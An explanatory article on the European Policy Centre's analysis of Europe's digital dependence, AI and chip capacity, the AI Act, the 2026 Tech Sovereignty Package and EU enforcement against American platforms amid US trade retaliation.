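# The European Policy Centre on digital sovereignty, technology geopolitics and European competitiveness

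## The European Policy Centre and the debate it joined

The European Policy Centre (EPC) is a think tank in Brussels that studies European Union policy and tries to influence it. Its analysts write about subjects including migration, EU enlargement and Europe's reliance on foreign digital technology, above all American cloud services, AI models and chips. EPC staff and outside contributors have proposed three main responses to this reliance: building more capacity in Europe, enforcing EU law against the dominant American companies, and making economic openness conditional on security.

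Stanley Crossick, a lawyer and lobbyist, founded the EPC with John Palmer, a former European editor of *The Guardian*, and Max Kohnstamm, a Dutch diplomat and close colleague of Jean Monnet, one of the architects of European integration. According to the European Policy Centre's *About us* page, they established it legally in 1996, but it began work in 1997 and counts its anniversaries from that year. One of its first papers, in May 1997, was about the EU's power to act in global trade. The centre has legally been a Belgian non-profit since 2003. Fabian Zuleeg is its chief executive and chief economist.

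The European Policy Centre now does most of its technology work in a programme called Europe's Political Economy, which Georg Riekeles heads. The programme covers the single market and digital, industrial, energy, trade and economic security policy, with semiconductors, AI and quantum technology among its priorities. It also runs the Brussels Economic Security Forum, which examines relations between the EU, the United States and China. Other parts of the centre cover some of the same subjects. The Social Europe and Well-being programme, for instance, issued a brief on European AI policy in 2024.

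### Money, members and authorship

The EPC had an income of €5,822,087 in 2025, according to its *Financing* page. About €3.3 million (57%) was mainly support for particular programmes, events and publications. Membership fees brought in €986,031 (17%). Another 21% came from grants, mainly €436,135 from the German foundation Stiftung Mercator, €400,000 from Belgium's King Baudouin Foundation and a €290,000 donation from the Norwegian energy company Equinor. The EU paid €290,000 towards running costs through its programme for citizens, equality, rights and values.

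The centre receives more EU money than that operating grant alone. The European Policy Centre's *Contributions to projects above 3000 € in 2024* lists €2,189,984 from the European Commission, the EU's executive, for research and foreign policy projects, about 63% of all the contributions listed. The next largest contributor, the Vodafone Institute, gave €211,500. Apple, Intel and the Chinese mission to the EU gave €50,000 each, and the American mission gave €26,577. On these figures, the Commission, which EPC analysts advise and criticise, contributes far more to the budget than any technology company.

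Companies also pay to be members, and these have included several whose power EPC authors want to limit. The EPC has more than 350 member organisations and charges a company between €3,000 and €12,500 a year, against €500 for a non-governmental organisation. The diplomatic section of its *Members* page includes the American, Chinese and British missions, the Taipei office and the representations of 11 of the 27 EU member states. The non-governmental section includes Amnesty International and Transparency International EU. An older, undated copy of the page, which covers every category, has Amazon, Apple and Google in the top "platinum" tier and Facebook, Huawei and TikTok among the corporate members.

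EPC publications carry a standard disclaimer. In the wording on the European Policy Centre's *Europe’s Political Economy* page, financial support is not an endorsement of the contents, "which reflect the views of the authors only". A paper is therefore evidence of what its authors think, and two EPC papers can contradict each other without the centre having changed its position. The disclaimer makes authors responsible for their arguments, but readers can only judge case by case whether a funder influenced the choice of subject.

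*Going beyond the AI Act* (Grossi, Torchio and Técourt, 2024) built on an EPC project about the social effects of digital technology that Google supported. A note at the end of the brief discloses this support, but Google does not appear in that year's list of larger project contributions. Despite Google's support, the brief called on the EU to use its competition powers to the full against foreign monopolies, and to extend the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms, to foreign cloud providers and possibly AI providers. Google sells both cloud services and AI. One recommendation against a funder's interest cannot prove that the funding had no influence, but it is evidence against the suspicion that Google bought a favourable paper.

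### Four terms that overlap

Much of the argument depends on four terms that politicians often use interchangeably. Suppose a public employment office in an EU country answers benefit claimants' questions with an American AI model that runs on an American company's cloud.

| Term | Meaning | Question for the employment office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digital sovereignty | The EU's ability to make and carry out its own choices about digital technology, free from control by foreign states or companies | Can the office decide how the service handles claimants' data, and move to another provider if it wants to? |
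| Strategic autonomy | The EU's capacity to act on its own interests, with partners where possible and alone where necessary | Could the EU take a decision that Washington dislikes without fearing for services like this one? |
| Competitiveness | In this debate, mainly the EU's ability to raise productivity and sustain growth relative to the United States and China | Does the service let staff handle more claims at lower cost? |
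| Economic security | Protection of an economy against coercion, disruption and harmful dependence | Do claimants still get answers if the provider cuts the office off? |

A measure that helps with one of these can do nothing for another, or make it worse. If the American service is the best and cheapest available, competitiveness is a reason to keep it. Keeping the data on a server in Frankfurt would not be enough to secure sovereignty, because the US CLOUD Act of 2018 can give American authorities access to data that American firms hold, wherever the server is. A backup contract with a second American provider would protect the office if the first one failed, but not if the US government ordered both to stop service. Moving everything to a single European supplier would remove the American legal claim but leave the office without a backup if that supplier failed.

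### The problem as an EPC analyst described it in 2020

In December 2020, the EPC published an early and wide-ranging treatment of these questions, *Fostering Europe’s Strategic Autonomy*, as part of a joint project with the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. In it, Andreas Aktoudianakis (2020), then the centre's EU digital policy analyst, noted that the Commission had used "sovereignty" and "strategic autonomy" interchangeably, and grouped these terms under "digital autonomy". He took his definition of sovereignty, "the ability to control outcomes and respond to the fundamental needs of the people", from a 2019 speech by Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank.

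The pandemic prompted the analysis, because Europeans had relied largely on American products such as Gmail, Zoom and Amazon's cloud to work and study during lockdown, and had few substitutes if one failed. Aktoudianakis examined five areas of weakness: cloud storage, the data that companies share with governments, the data that platforms collect from consumers, 5G mobile networks, and AI.

Cloud computing was the starkest case. In 2019 Amazon held 45% of the world market for rented computing infrastructure, Microsoft 17.9% and Google 5.3%, and no European company was in the top five. Aktoudianakis cited an estimate that 92% of the data produced in the West was stored in the United States and 4% in Europe. In July 2020 the EU's Court of Justice also struck down Privacy Shield, the legal basis on which more than 5,300 American companies received personal data from Europe.

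In 5G, the worry was China and its equipment makers Huawei and ZTE. Aktoudianakis added that relying on one supplier is harmful even if the supplier is European, because a network operator that buys from one manufacturer is tied to it for years. This point applies well beyond telecoms. On AI, he credited Europe with excellent researchers and a highly automated industry, but found too little private investment and slow uptake by companies and governments. The EU's share of world spending on research and development fell from 22% in 2000 to 18% in 2016, while China's rose from 5% to 23%.

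He arranged the response under three verbs, "brace", "empower" and "engage".

Bracing meant finding out where the EU depended on foreign suppliers and reducing the worst cases, along with unfair competition in digital markets.

Empowering took up most of the paper. Aktoudianakis wanted the EU to remove the barriers that stop small companies from selling in other member states. About 55% of large EU companies traded across borders inside the EU, against 20% to 40% of medium-sized ones. The unfinished single market therefore favoured big firms, which in the digital sector were mostly foreign. He backed common European pools of industrial data and Gaia-X, a Franco-German project to offer an alternative to American cloud providers. He also called for more public and private research funding and better digital skills. He supported the Digital Markets Act, which the Commission had proposed that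 same month, and wanted a further framework requiring dominant companies to share data with smaller ones.

Under "engage", the EU was to use the pull of its market to shape international rules on data, AI and the taxation of digital companies, ideally with the incoming Biden administration. He advised against an outright ban on Huawei, arguing that it would take competitive pressure off European manufacturers and could leave start-ups with worse networks. He preferred to spread the risk among suppliers and help European firms invest more. Huawei had spent around $14.8 billion on research and development in 2018, compared with around $5 billion at Nokia and around $4 billion at Ericsson.

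The paper matters for what came later because Aktoudianakis was uneasy about regulation and insisted that sovereignty does not mean independence. He favoured strict rules for the technology giants but conceded that the EU had arguably rushed into regulating data before it had a digital industry able to compete. He thought that requiring safety assessments for AI might deter small European developers and tempt regulators to keep foreign rivals out. He also called independence in technology unsustainable and warned that protectionism would bring quick gains to a few sectors but weaken the economy afterwards.

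The paper describes Europe's dependence better than it plans a response. It does not estimate what a European cloud able to rival Amazon's would cost or how long it would take to build. The 92% figure describes where data is stored, which is a poor guide to who controls it. Aktoudianakis treated data as the resource that connected all these issues and mentioned chips only briefly, in a passage on 5G that puts Europe's share of the world semiconductor market at 10%. The emphasis on data was reasonable two years before ChatGPT, but it left out most of what Europeans now worry about, namely who trains the largest AI models and who owns the computing power to do it.

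### Draghi's diagnosis

Those worries moved to the centre of EU policy with a report by Draghi, by then also a former prime minister of Italy. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen asked him for it in September 2023, according to the European Commission's *The future of European competitiveness* page, and he delivered it a year later.

Draghi started from growth, writing in the foreword to *The future of European competitiveness* (2024) that real disposable income per person had grown almost twice as much in the United States as in the EU since 2000. He traced the gap in output mainly to slower productivity growth in Europe, and put much of the blame on digital technology. The Italian news agency ANSA (2024) reported that when his team took the American high-tech sector out of the figures, EU productivity came out slightly ahead. The exercise shows where the gap lies but is less informative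 about its causes, since any economy looks worse without its best sector.

AI was Draghi's main example of a gap about to widen. Around 70% of foundation models (the large, general-purpose models on which developers build other AI products) had come from the United States since 2017. ANSA gives a more exact figure of 73% and adds that American companies received 61% of the world's funding for AI start-ups. *With AI, EU has opportunity to capitalise on digital, says Draghi* (Kroet, 2024) reports that three American companies held over 65% of the cloud market, which Draghi's report treated as largely lost to Europe. The same three companies had 68% in the figures Aktoudianakis used. The two numbers may not measure quite the same market, but they show no improvement in Europe's position in between. Draghi still saw an opening in AI, but also a danger that the EU would end up "completely dependent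 on AI models developed abroad", as quoted in heise online's *Draghi competition report*.

Draghi gave several reasons for the lag. Europe invested too little in new technology, and its companies were slow to adopt what others had invented. Techzine's *European competitiveness under pressure due to overly strict and complex policies* identifies late adoption and overly strict legislation as the main causes in his account. Fragmentation made both worse. A start-up in one American state can sell to the whole country under broadly similar conditions, while a European one meets new rules and procedures at each border. Growing therefore costs more in Europe, and investors have less reason to fund it. Draghi asked for less regulation and for more uniform rules across the EU.

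He also asked for an additional €750–800 billion a year. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, cites the upper figure and notes that it combines public and private investment. The sum is for the whole European economy, and AI would get only part of it.

People in Brussels have long quoted the 70% figure, and it can be used to support opposite remedies. Developers might have stayed away because of European rules or because they could not raise capital, or American cloud companies might have used their position to keep rivals small. Any of these would produce the same figure. Draghi's evidence establishes that Europe is behind in making AI models and gives good reason to think this matters for growth, but it cannot by itself show which causes matter most.

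Governments have been slow to act on Draghi's advice. The Tony Blair Institute's *Europe in the Age of AI* counts nearly 400 recommendations in his report, of which 11% have been carried out so far. When Draghi returned to Brussels in September 2025, he said the United States had produced 40 large foundation models in 2024, China 15 and the EU three, according to Particle News' *Draghi Warns EU Is Falling Further Behind* (2025).

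## Why Europe lags in AI, and what to do about compute and chips

The EPC published its own explanation of Europe's lag in AI in June 2024, three months before Draghi's report. In *Going beyond the AI Act*, Grossi and colleagues named five causes: too little money, dependence on foreign chips and cloud services, a skills shortage, the emigration of talent, and 27 national AI strategies drawn up separately.

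### The June 2024 diagnosis

To show the shortage of money, Grossi and colleagues compared EU and US public spending. The EU's Digital Europe programme made €2.1 billion available for AI research and development over 2021–2027, an average of about €0.3 billion a year. The US government spent roughly ten times that average, $3.2 billion, on AI-related innovation in 2023 alone. The brief also lists €665 million from two other EU schemes, which would raise the EU average to about €0.4 billion a year if spread over the same period.

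This comparison probably overstates the gap in public money, which is likely to be narrower than ten to one. It omits Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, and whatever the 27 national governments spend on AI, even though the EU budget is only a small part of public spending in Europe. The brief does not contain the figures needed to calculate the real gap.

Private investment is the bigger problem. The United States accounted for 70% of private AI investment in 2023. Grossi and colleagues partly blamed the EU's failure, after ten years, to finish its capital markets union, a plan to let savings and investment move freely between member states. They added that European finance concentrates on start-ups and small firms and neglects mid-sized companies, which makes it harder for successful businesses to grow.

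No European company makes chips that can compete with those of Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI processors. European developers who cannot buy enough chips rent computing capacity instead, mostly from non-European cloud companies. The brief calls this dependence a root cause of Europe's lag, but it is also partly a result, since American cloud companies can pay for chips with income from large businesses of a kind that Europe never built.

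At least 62% of companies looking for computing specialists in 2021 had trouble hiring them. Many scientists and engineers trained in Europe leave for the United States, which Grossi and colleagues attribute to weak research facilities, low wages and poor working conditions in some countries. People also move from poorer European regions to richer ones, so a country that attracts talent may be taking it from a neighbour. The Commission had set up platforms to coordinate the 27 national strategies, but the platforms mostly collected information, much of it thin or out of date.

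The brief ends with 13 recommendations. Grossi and colleagues wanted the EU to finish the capital markets union, invest in "a fully European cloud initiative" and fund more cross-border research. They asked for free AI training in several languages, a database of AI jobs outside universities, and grants for small language models, which need much less data and computing power than the largest systems. They argued that Europe could specialise in models for its many languages and offer them to other countries that want an alternative to American and Chinese technology. Neither the brief nor Aktoudianakis's 2020 paper estimates the cost of a European cloud.

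Draghi agreed with much of this, especially on fragmented markets and scarce capital. But he gave more weight to companies' slow adoption of technology, while the brief is mostly about Europe's ability to produce it. He also considered the cloud market largely lost and wanted less regulation, whereas Grossi and colleagues wanted some further rules for AI.

### EPC analysts on Draghi and the Commission's AI plan

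A week after Draghi published his report, the EPC policy analyst Folkman (2024), in *Finding economic security through growth*, read it as an argument that "a poorer Europe is a less secure Europe". Folkman noted that Draghi thought it "unrealistic at this stage" for the EU to own large chip factories, and wanted public contracts for cloud computing to keep key elements of security and encryption in public hands. Draghi also proposed that competition authorities consider security and resilience when they judge mergers. Folkman expected a fight over this, because competition law is mostly backward-looking and companies dislike legal uncertainty, but he supported the general direction. His commentary covered energy, raw materials, chips and procurement, but not AI.

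In spring 2025, the Commission presented its AI Continent Action Plan, which drew on Draghi's report and covered computing infrastructure, data, adoption, skills and easier compliance with EU law. In *A first look at the EU's AI Continent Action Plan*, Giulia Torchio (2025), an EPC policy analyst who had co-written the 2024 brief, called the plan a step in the right direction but doubted that the money matched the ambition. The plan relied on InvestAI, a scheme to raise €200 billion, partly for AI gigafactories, which are very large AI computing centres that the EU plans to support with public and private money. Torchio pointed out that only 10% of the total was new money, for the gigafactories. The other 90% would come from existing digital funds and partnerships with companies.

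Her figure fits an account by Kyosovska and Renda (2025) at CEPS, another Brussels think tank. Their *EU Plans for AI (Giga)Factories* described InvestAI as €200 billion of mostly private investment and put the public contribution to large-scale infrastructure at up to €20 billion, which is also 10%. But public money is not necessarily new, because the Commission can move it from existing programmes, so the 10% is best read as an upper limit on new public funding.

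Even the full €200 billion would leave Europe far behind the United States. Semafor's *Europe at risk of AI-driven irrelevance* reports a warning from a group of AI policy thinkers that Europe hosts 5% of the world's AI compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models), against 80% in the United States. American technology companies spent more than $400 billion in 2025, largely on AI infrastructure, while the EU's €200 billion covers several years.

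Torchio also feared that the Commission's promised simplification of the AI rules could turn into deregulation before the main law had taken full effect.

### Whether regulation causes the lag

That law, the AI Act, came into force in August 2024. It sets duties according to how risky a use of AI is and bans some uses. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots and that other companies build products on.

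Draghi named overly strict legislation as one of the main reasons for Europe's weakness. The AI Act itself cannot explain most of the gap he described, because his count of foundation models starts in 2017, seven years before the Act became law. Older laws are a more plausible cause, above all the EU's data protection regulation, which has applied since 2018. The prospect of the AI Act may also have deterred investors after the Commission proposed it in 2021.

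Grossi and colleagues argued that some regulation could even help. Most European AI companies are small, and they will probably build on models from outside the EU. A Portuguese company might, for example, sell a tool for sorting insurance claims that runs on an American model. If the law puts all the duties on the Portuguese company, it has to assess a model it did not make and cannot inspect. Requiring the American developer to test and document the model first would shift much of the cost outside Europe. Some member states strongly opposed these duties during the negotiations, but the duties stayed in the law.

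Later EPC work gives this argument some support. The Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help model makers comply with the Act. In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, Torchio and Goodger (2025) thought the code would cut paperwork and make the law more predictable. Most Western developers of general-purpose models backed it or said they would, and only one of the largest companies had refused to sign. This suggests that the developers could accept the rules, although they had lobbied hard to weaken them. Torchio and Goodger conceded that defining "systemic risk" (the category with the strictest duties) too broadly could burden developers of models that pose little danger.

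The argument works as long as the model makers are foreign, but the 2024 brief also calls for Europe to make models, and a European developer would face the same duties with less money to meet them. The brief only partly addresses this problem. Grossi and colleagues suggested adjusting the burden to each company's capacity to comply and to its strategic value for the EU. Adjusting for capacity is ordinary policy for small firms, but adjusting for strategic value would mean lighter rules for favoured European companies, and American companies would have good reason to call that discrimination. Developers could also pass their costs on to European customers or delay releases in Europe, and the brief discusses neither possibility.

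Adoption figures also weaken the case that regulation is the main reason Europe lags. According to Kyosovska and Renda, 13.5% of European companies used AI in 2024, against an EU target of 75% by 2030. About 41% of large companies used it, but only 11% to 21% of small and medium-sized ones. Large and small firms operate under much the same laws, so something else, such as money or skills, must explain part of the gap. But compliance is a heavier burden for small firms, so Draghi's complaint still has some merit.

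His argument may be stronger when applied to rules that have nothing to do with AI. A policy brief of September 2026, summarised on the think tank Bruegel's *Artificial intelligence* page, concludes that capital alone will not close Europe's compute gap and calls for faster permits and better access to the electricity grid. A government could improve both without amending the AI Act.

### Building capacity or specialising

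The case for gigafactories is that European developers now depend on foreign cloud companies or on public supercomputers designed for other kinds of science. Gigafactories would let European companies and researchers train large models under European law. Each would have at least 100,000 advanced chips, and the Commission plans to support up to five. Smaller "AI factories", with up to 25,000 chips each, are already under way.

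Kyosovska and Renda supported the effort but thought the Commission was putting the sites in the wrong places. They examined the 13 AI factories announced before October 2025, using data on patents, scientific papers, start-up investment, job vacancies and electricity prices. Most were outside Europe's leading AI centres, and only the Swedish and Finnish ones would pay energy prices comparable to those in the United States and China.

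The energy finding is the more serious of the two. Distance from talent need not matter much, because a developer in Paris can train a model on chips in Finland over a network. High electricity prices, however, raise the cost of every hour of use, and each gigafactory will use as much electricity as a medium-sized city. The study covers the smaller factories, many of which grew out of existing supercomputers, so the Commission could still choose better sites for the gigafactories.

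The other difficulty is the chips, most of which Nvidia will probably supply, along with CUDA, the proprietary software developers use to program its processors. Changing supplier would then mean changing software too. A gigafactory's data centre could therefore be under European control while the EU still depended on an American company for the chips and software inside it. Kyosovska and Renda recommended buying from several suppliers, preferring open designs and investing in types of AI that do not need Nvidia's kind of chip. They thought the best Europe could hope for was to buy American technology while gradually building its own.

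Making the chips in Europe is harder still. The EU's first Chips Act, in 2023, aimed to raise Europe's share of world production of advanced chips to 20% by 2030. Bruegel's *Revamping Europe's chips strategy* (2026) describes what went wrong. The Act was supposed to bring in roughly €43 billion of public investment, but the Commission controlled only €4.5 billion of it, and by the end of 2025 it had approved €13.75 billion in national subsidies. In July 2025 Intel cancelled the Act's flagship project, a planned factory in Magdeburg, Germany, mainly because it had too few committed customers. Europe's largest buyers of chips are carmakers and industrial companies, which mostly do not need the most advanced ones.

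Bruegel concludes that European self-sufficiency in chips is unattainable and perhaps undesirable. Taiwan and South Korea took decades to develop their dense networks of suppliers and experienced engineers, and European customers might refuse to pay more for local chips. Bruegel recommends strengthening the parts of the industry that other countries cannot do without, such as the machines that the Dutch company ASML builds for making advanced chips.

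In software, Europe could likewise avoid the most expensive contest and find a niche by developing small language models. Kyosovska and Renda do not argue for small models, but they describe a cheaper alternative to the energy-hungry approach built around Nvidia's best chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek made a powerful model with only about 2,000 less advanced Nvidia chips. That model was cheap but not small, so it shows only that a developer can do well without the largest budget. A small model trained on Latvian or Portuguese could serve a public employment office well and run on the office's own computers.

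As a strategy for closing the gap, the advice looks weaker in late 2026 than it did in 2024. ICLE's *Build AI, Don't Block Access*, an American policy brief from May 2026, finds that the gap between the most capable AI systems and the next-best alternatives is growing. *Tech Sovereignty*, from the Swedish European policy institute SIEPS, likewise describes American firms as pulling further ahead in AI, cloud and chips. A small model does not replace a leading one for difficult work such as advanced software engineering. Microsoft was also already developing small models when the EPC brief came out, and the brief cited its announcement of one, Phi-3, as evidence that such models were promising.

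Relying on foreign companies for the best models has also become riskier. In July, Meyers (2026) wrote in *Europe's Tech Sovereignty Package is about reducing risk, not building strength* that Washington had stopped the American company Anthropic from giving foreign users its most advanced models. In October, Bruegel discussed a Chinese move to restrict foreign use of Chinese models. If either country cut off access, small European models would be a useful reserve, even if they were worse than the models they replaced. Specialising therefore does more for economic security than for competitiveness, although the 2024 brief recommended it mainly for competitiveness.

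### The Tech Sovereignty Package

The Commission tried to do some of everything in the Tech Sovereignty Package, which it proposed on 3 June 2026. The package contains two draft laws, the Cloud and AI Development Act and the Chips Act 2.0, along with a strategy for open-source software and a plan for digital technology in the energy sector.

Under the cloud proposal, governments would identify which of their public systems depend on foreign cloud services, decide how much sovereignty each system needs, and buy accordingly. *EU Tech Sovereignty Package*, from the German think tank cep, describes four proposed tiers of cloud services, with criteria linked to control. An employment office, for example, could no longer choose a cloud for benefit claims on price and quality alone. Companies that fail the criteria could be barred from some work, according to Jahangir (2026) in *EU Unveils Sweeping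 Tech Sovereignty Push, Balancing Autonomy with Openness*. The proposal goes part of the way towards the European cloud that the EPC brief called for in 2024. It would direct public customers to providers that meet the criteria, but the EU would not build a cloud itself.

The same law aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years, at a cost of around €200 billion, most of it private. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) gives 2036 as the date for that sum and lists another €120 billion for chips and €100 billion for cloud, AI and gigafactories. It notes that these are mostly targets for money the Commission hopes to mobilise. Torchio's objection to InvestAI, that a target does not show how much the EU will pay, applies here too.

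The main new idea in the European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026) is to create demand for chips as well as build factories. Public buyers could consider security of supply alongside price when buying equipment for essential services. New "demand accelerators" would connect chipmakers with companies that agree in advance to buy their output. These measures address the lack of customers that ended Intel's plan for Magdeburg. Bruegel had warned three weeks earlier that such measures distort markets and might achieve little, because governments buy only a small share of the world's chips.

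The Commission also wants a plant for the most advanced chips, with pilot production between 2030 and 2033. Bruegel had called leading-edge production in the EU unrealistic in the near future. The Commission expects new European data centres to provide some of the demand, but AI chip designers would have to place orders with the European plant for that to work. If the data centres are filled with Nvidia processors made in Asia, as the CEPS study gives reason to expect, they won't create any demand for the plant.

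Critics disagree about what the package is for. Meyers argued that reducing Europe's vulnerability is only half the task and that the other half is making its economy more competitive. The Centre for European Reform's *Should the EU's tech sovereignty package make Europe richer or safer?* (2026) calls the Commission pragmatic for insisting that the cloud proposal does not shut out foreign firms, since this limits tension with Washington. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that several European organisations support the proposal, while others, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory.

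Both draft laws need the approval of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments. The cloud law was still going through that process on 18 November 2026. Blancato (2026), in *EU Tech Sovereignty Package Policy Brief*, noted that the Commission had softened a requirement for public bodies to buy European, to avoid further conflict with the United States, and that lawmakers could still make the text stricter.

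## American technology companies and the enforcement of EU law

The Commission softened its cloud proposal partly to avoid a conflict with Washington. *Doubling down, not backing down*, which the EPC published in February 2025, had argued against that kind of caution. Max von Thun, Europe director of the Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group, wrote it with Georg Riekeles of the EPC and Pencho Kuzev of the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, the German foundation behind the EPC's 2020 project on strategic autonomy.

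### The argument

The three authors think American platforms harm Europe in two ways. The platforms exploit the businesses and consumers that depend on them and keep European rivals from growing. They also spread disinformation and illegal content, which damages elections and public debate. The authors trace both harms to the companies' size and market power. They accuse the Commission of dealing with each harm separately for 15 years, using remedies so narrow that companies could treat fines of billions of euros as a cost of doing business.

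Trump had just returned to office, and his allies were threatening the EU over its treatment of American companies. Von Thun and colleagues called relaxing enforcement to placate him "a huge tactical blunder", because a government that gains something by threatening will threaten again. Europe would also lose its chance to become less dependent on American technology companies, since start-ups cannot grow while the largest companies control access to customers. They wanted the Commission to continue its investigations at full speed and have harsher measures ready.

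Market power explains high app-store fees well, but disinformation less well. A small social network funded by advertising also profits from posts that keep people angry and scrolling, so breaking up a large one could produce several companies with the same incentive. The paper also gives no estimate of how much European business the large technology companies have suppressed.

They cite the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's figure for 2021, when the United States exported $283 billion of digitally deliverable services to Europe, almost twice what Europe sold in return. These exports had reached $320 billion by 2023, or 49% of all American exports of such services, according to AmCham EU's *The Transatlantic Economy 2025* (2025).

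This figure covers more than technology, because "digitally deliverable" services are any that a supplier could send over a network, whether or not the supplier is a technology company. In a report on the similar category of "digitally tradeable services", the U.S. Chamber of Commerce includes legal advice, banking, insurance and accounting as well as software and cloud computing. The figure also includes exports to European countries outside the EU. Of the $307 billion in digitally deliverable services that the United States exported to Europe in 2022, $187 billion went to the EU, according to Project DISCO, a technology policy blog.

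Market share, such as the American companies' lead in cloud computing, is a better measure of dependence than a trade total, which does not show whether buyers could switch. A firm can replace an American consultant fairly easily, but a hospital with its records in Amazon's cloud cannot move them in a week. The $283 billion is better evidence of Europe's leverage, because it shows that American companies have a lot to lose there.

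### The three laws

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a competition law that applies before anyone has proved an abuse. Ordinary competition cases can take years because the Commission has to show that a company misused its power. Under the DMA, the Commission designates the largest platforms as "gatekeepers", which must follow a fixed list of rules. For example, a gatekeeper may not rank its own services above those of rivals or stop app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

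The Digital Services Act (DSA) deals with content and safety. The largest platforms must assess and reduce the risks they create in four areas: illegal content, fundamental rights, elections and public security, and health and the protection of minors. If the Commission suspects a breach, it opens proceedings, publishes preliminary findings and hears the company's defence. It can then impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover or accept binding commitments. As a last resort, a national court can order a platform's suspension, but only if the infringement involves a crime that threatens someone's life or safety and no other power can stop it.

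The Anti-Coercion Instrument, a trade law adopted in 2023, applies when a foreign country uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state change a decision. The member states must first agree, by qualified majority, that coercion is taking place. The Commission can then impose tariffs, restrict services and investment, exclude companies from public contracts or suspend intellectual property protection. The EU created the instrument after China put trade pressure on individual member states and the first Trump administration imposed sanctions that affected European companies.

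### Bans, break-ups and retaliation

Von Thun and colleagues wanted the Commission to consider three measures stronger than fines.

The first was to ban services that seriously harm European security or democracy. They cited Brazil, where X obeyed a content moderation law only after the country suspended the platform. They also proposed amending the DSA to allow permanent bans on platforms that engage in election interference, espionage or foreign propaganda. "Foreign propaganda" is much vaguer than the present test of a threat to life or safety, and this change would give the most support to American accusations of censorship.

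EU competition law already allows break-ups, but the Commission has rarely used them. The authors wanted to make them easier, and pointed out that the US Justice Department was itself trying to break up Google.

European Policy Centre analysts wanted the EU to use the Anti-Coercion Instrument if Washington tried to stop it from enforcing its laws, and perhaps to target companies close to Trump. The EU could put tariffs on Tesla's cars or bar the dominant cloud providers from public contracts. If it barred those providers, the employment office from the earlier example would have to find another cloud, whether or not a European one worked as well.

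They also proposed six actions to make enforcement more effective:

1. Treat unfair competition, disinformation and privacy violations as effects of the companies' scale, and treat the companies as political actors.
2. Make the Commission's departments and the data protection authorities work together.
3. Spend more on enforcement, using levies on large platforms, an EU digital services tax or part of the fines.
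4. Give campaigners, consumer groups and researchers a formal role, and help those that have lost American government funding.
5. Build political support through a new committee of the European Parliament, and put pressure on Ireland, Luxembourg and other states that fail to enforce EU law against the companies they host.
6. Form an alliance with other governments that face American pressure, such as Canada, Brazil, India, Japan and the United Kingdom.

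### The case for caution

The most serious objection concerns defence. In July 2025, in Turnberry, Scotland, von der Leyen accepted an American tariff of 15% on most EU goods after Trump had threatened 30%. António Costa, who chairs meetings of EU national leaders as president of the European Council, defended the deal. Riekeles and Folkman quote him in the European Policy Centre's *Brussels Economic Security Review* (2026) as saying that "escalating tensions with a key ally over tariffs" while the EU's eastern border was under threat "would have been an imprudent risk".

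The February 2025 paper predicted that weakness over technology would encourage American bullying over Ukraine as well, but it did not explain what the EU should do if Washington responded to a platform ban by withholding weapons or intelligence. A government could agree that weakness encourages bullying and still decide that a ban is too risky.

Other critics worry about the quality of the European alternatives. In The Irish Times' *Can Europe break free of American tech supremacy?*, Dariusz Standerski, a Polish digital affairs official, said, "When you want to buy European, you need to have something to buy". Alexandre Roure of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include many of the large American companies, warned in the same article against "forcing the use of certain companies at the expense of efficiency". Roure was objecting to market restrictions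 and preferences for European suppliers, so his argument is strong against cloud bans but much weaker against the DMA. He also said Europe's priority should be to stop a single cloud vendor from locking customers in, which is close to the DMA's purpose.

American critics say the DMA itself discriminates against US companies. In *Trump Admin Is Right to Use Section 301* (2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, objects to "reverse-engineered gatekeeper thresholds, which overwhelmingly capture U.S. firms". Most gatekeepers are American, although TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, is also one. But any law aimed at the largest platforms would apply mostly to American companies. To show discrimination, the critics would need to find a European company with similar power that falls below the thresholds.

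The cost of compliance is hard to establish. Steptoe's *The EU's Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations* estimates that the DMA and DSA together cost American companies up to $50 billion a year. The law firm based this figure on an assumption that the companies spend 2% of their global revenue on compliance, rather than on measured spending.

### Enforcement since February 2025

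Von Thun and colleagues feared that the Commission was about to back down. The Commission has kept issuing decisions, although most of the fines were modest for companies of this size.

| Date | Company | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Apple | €500 million under the DMA, for restricting how app developers could steer customers to other offers |
| April 2025 | Meta | €200 million under the DMA, for making users accept personalised advertising or pay |
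| September 2025 | Google | €2.95 billion under ordinary competition law, over its advertising technology |
| December 2025 | X | €120 million under the DSA, for breaches including the deceptive design of its paid blue checkmark |
| July 2026 | Google | €890 million under the DMA, over search rankings and restrictions in its app store |

Washington's response became more specific after the fine on X, when the US Trade Representative's office threatened "fees or restrictions" on European services, as TechInformed's *U.S. threatens fees or restrictions on European service providers* reports. The companies it named included the software group SAP, the delivery company DHL and the French AI developer Mistral, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. Mistral's inclusion is awkward for anyone who wants both strict enforcement and a stronger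 European AI industry, because US retaliation could harm one of Europe's few makers of large models.

In April 2026, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said Washington was discussing the DMA with the Commission "really for the first time ever", as quoted in ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026). The Commission still fined Google three months later. *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices* (Superville and Binkley, 2026) reported that Trump announced a trade investigation the next day. He predicted "a substantial TARIFF" and said the fines would be "entirely reversed". The investigation was to use Section 301, an American law that allows tariffs and other sanctions against countries whose trade practices Washington finds unreasonable or discriminatory.

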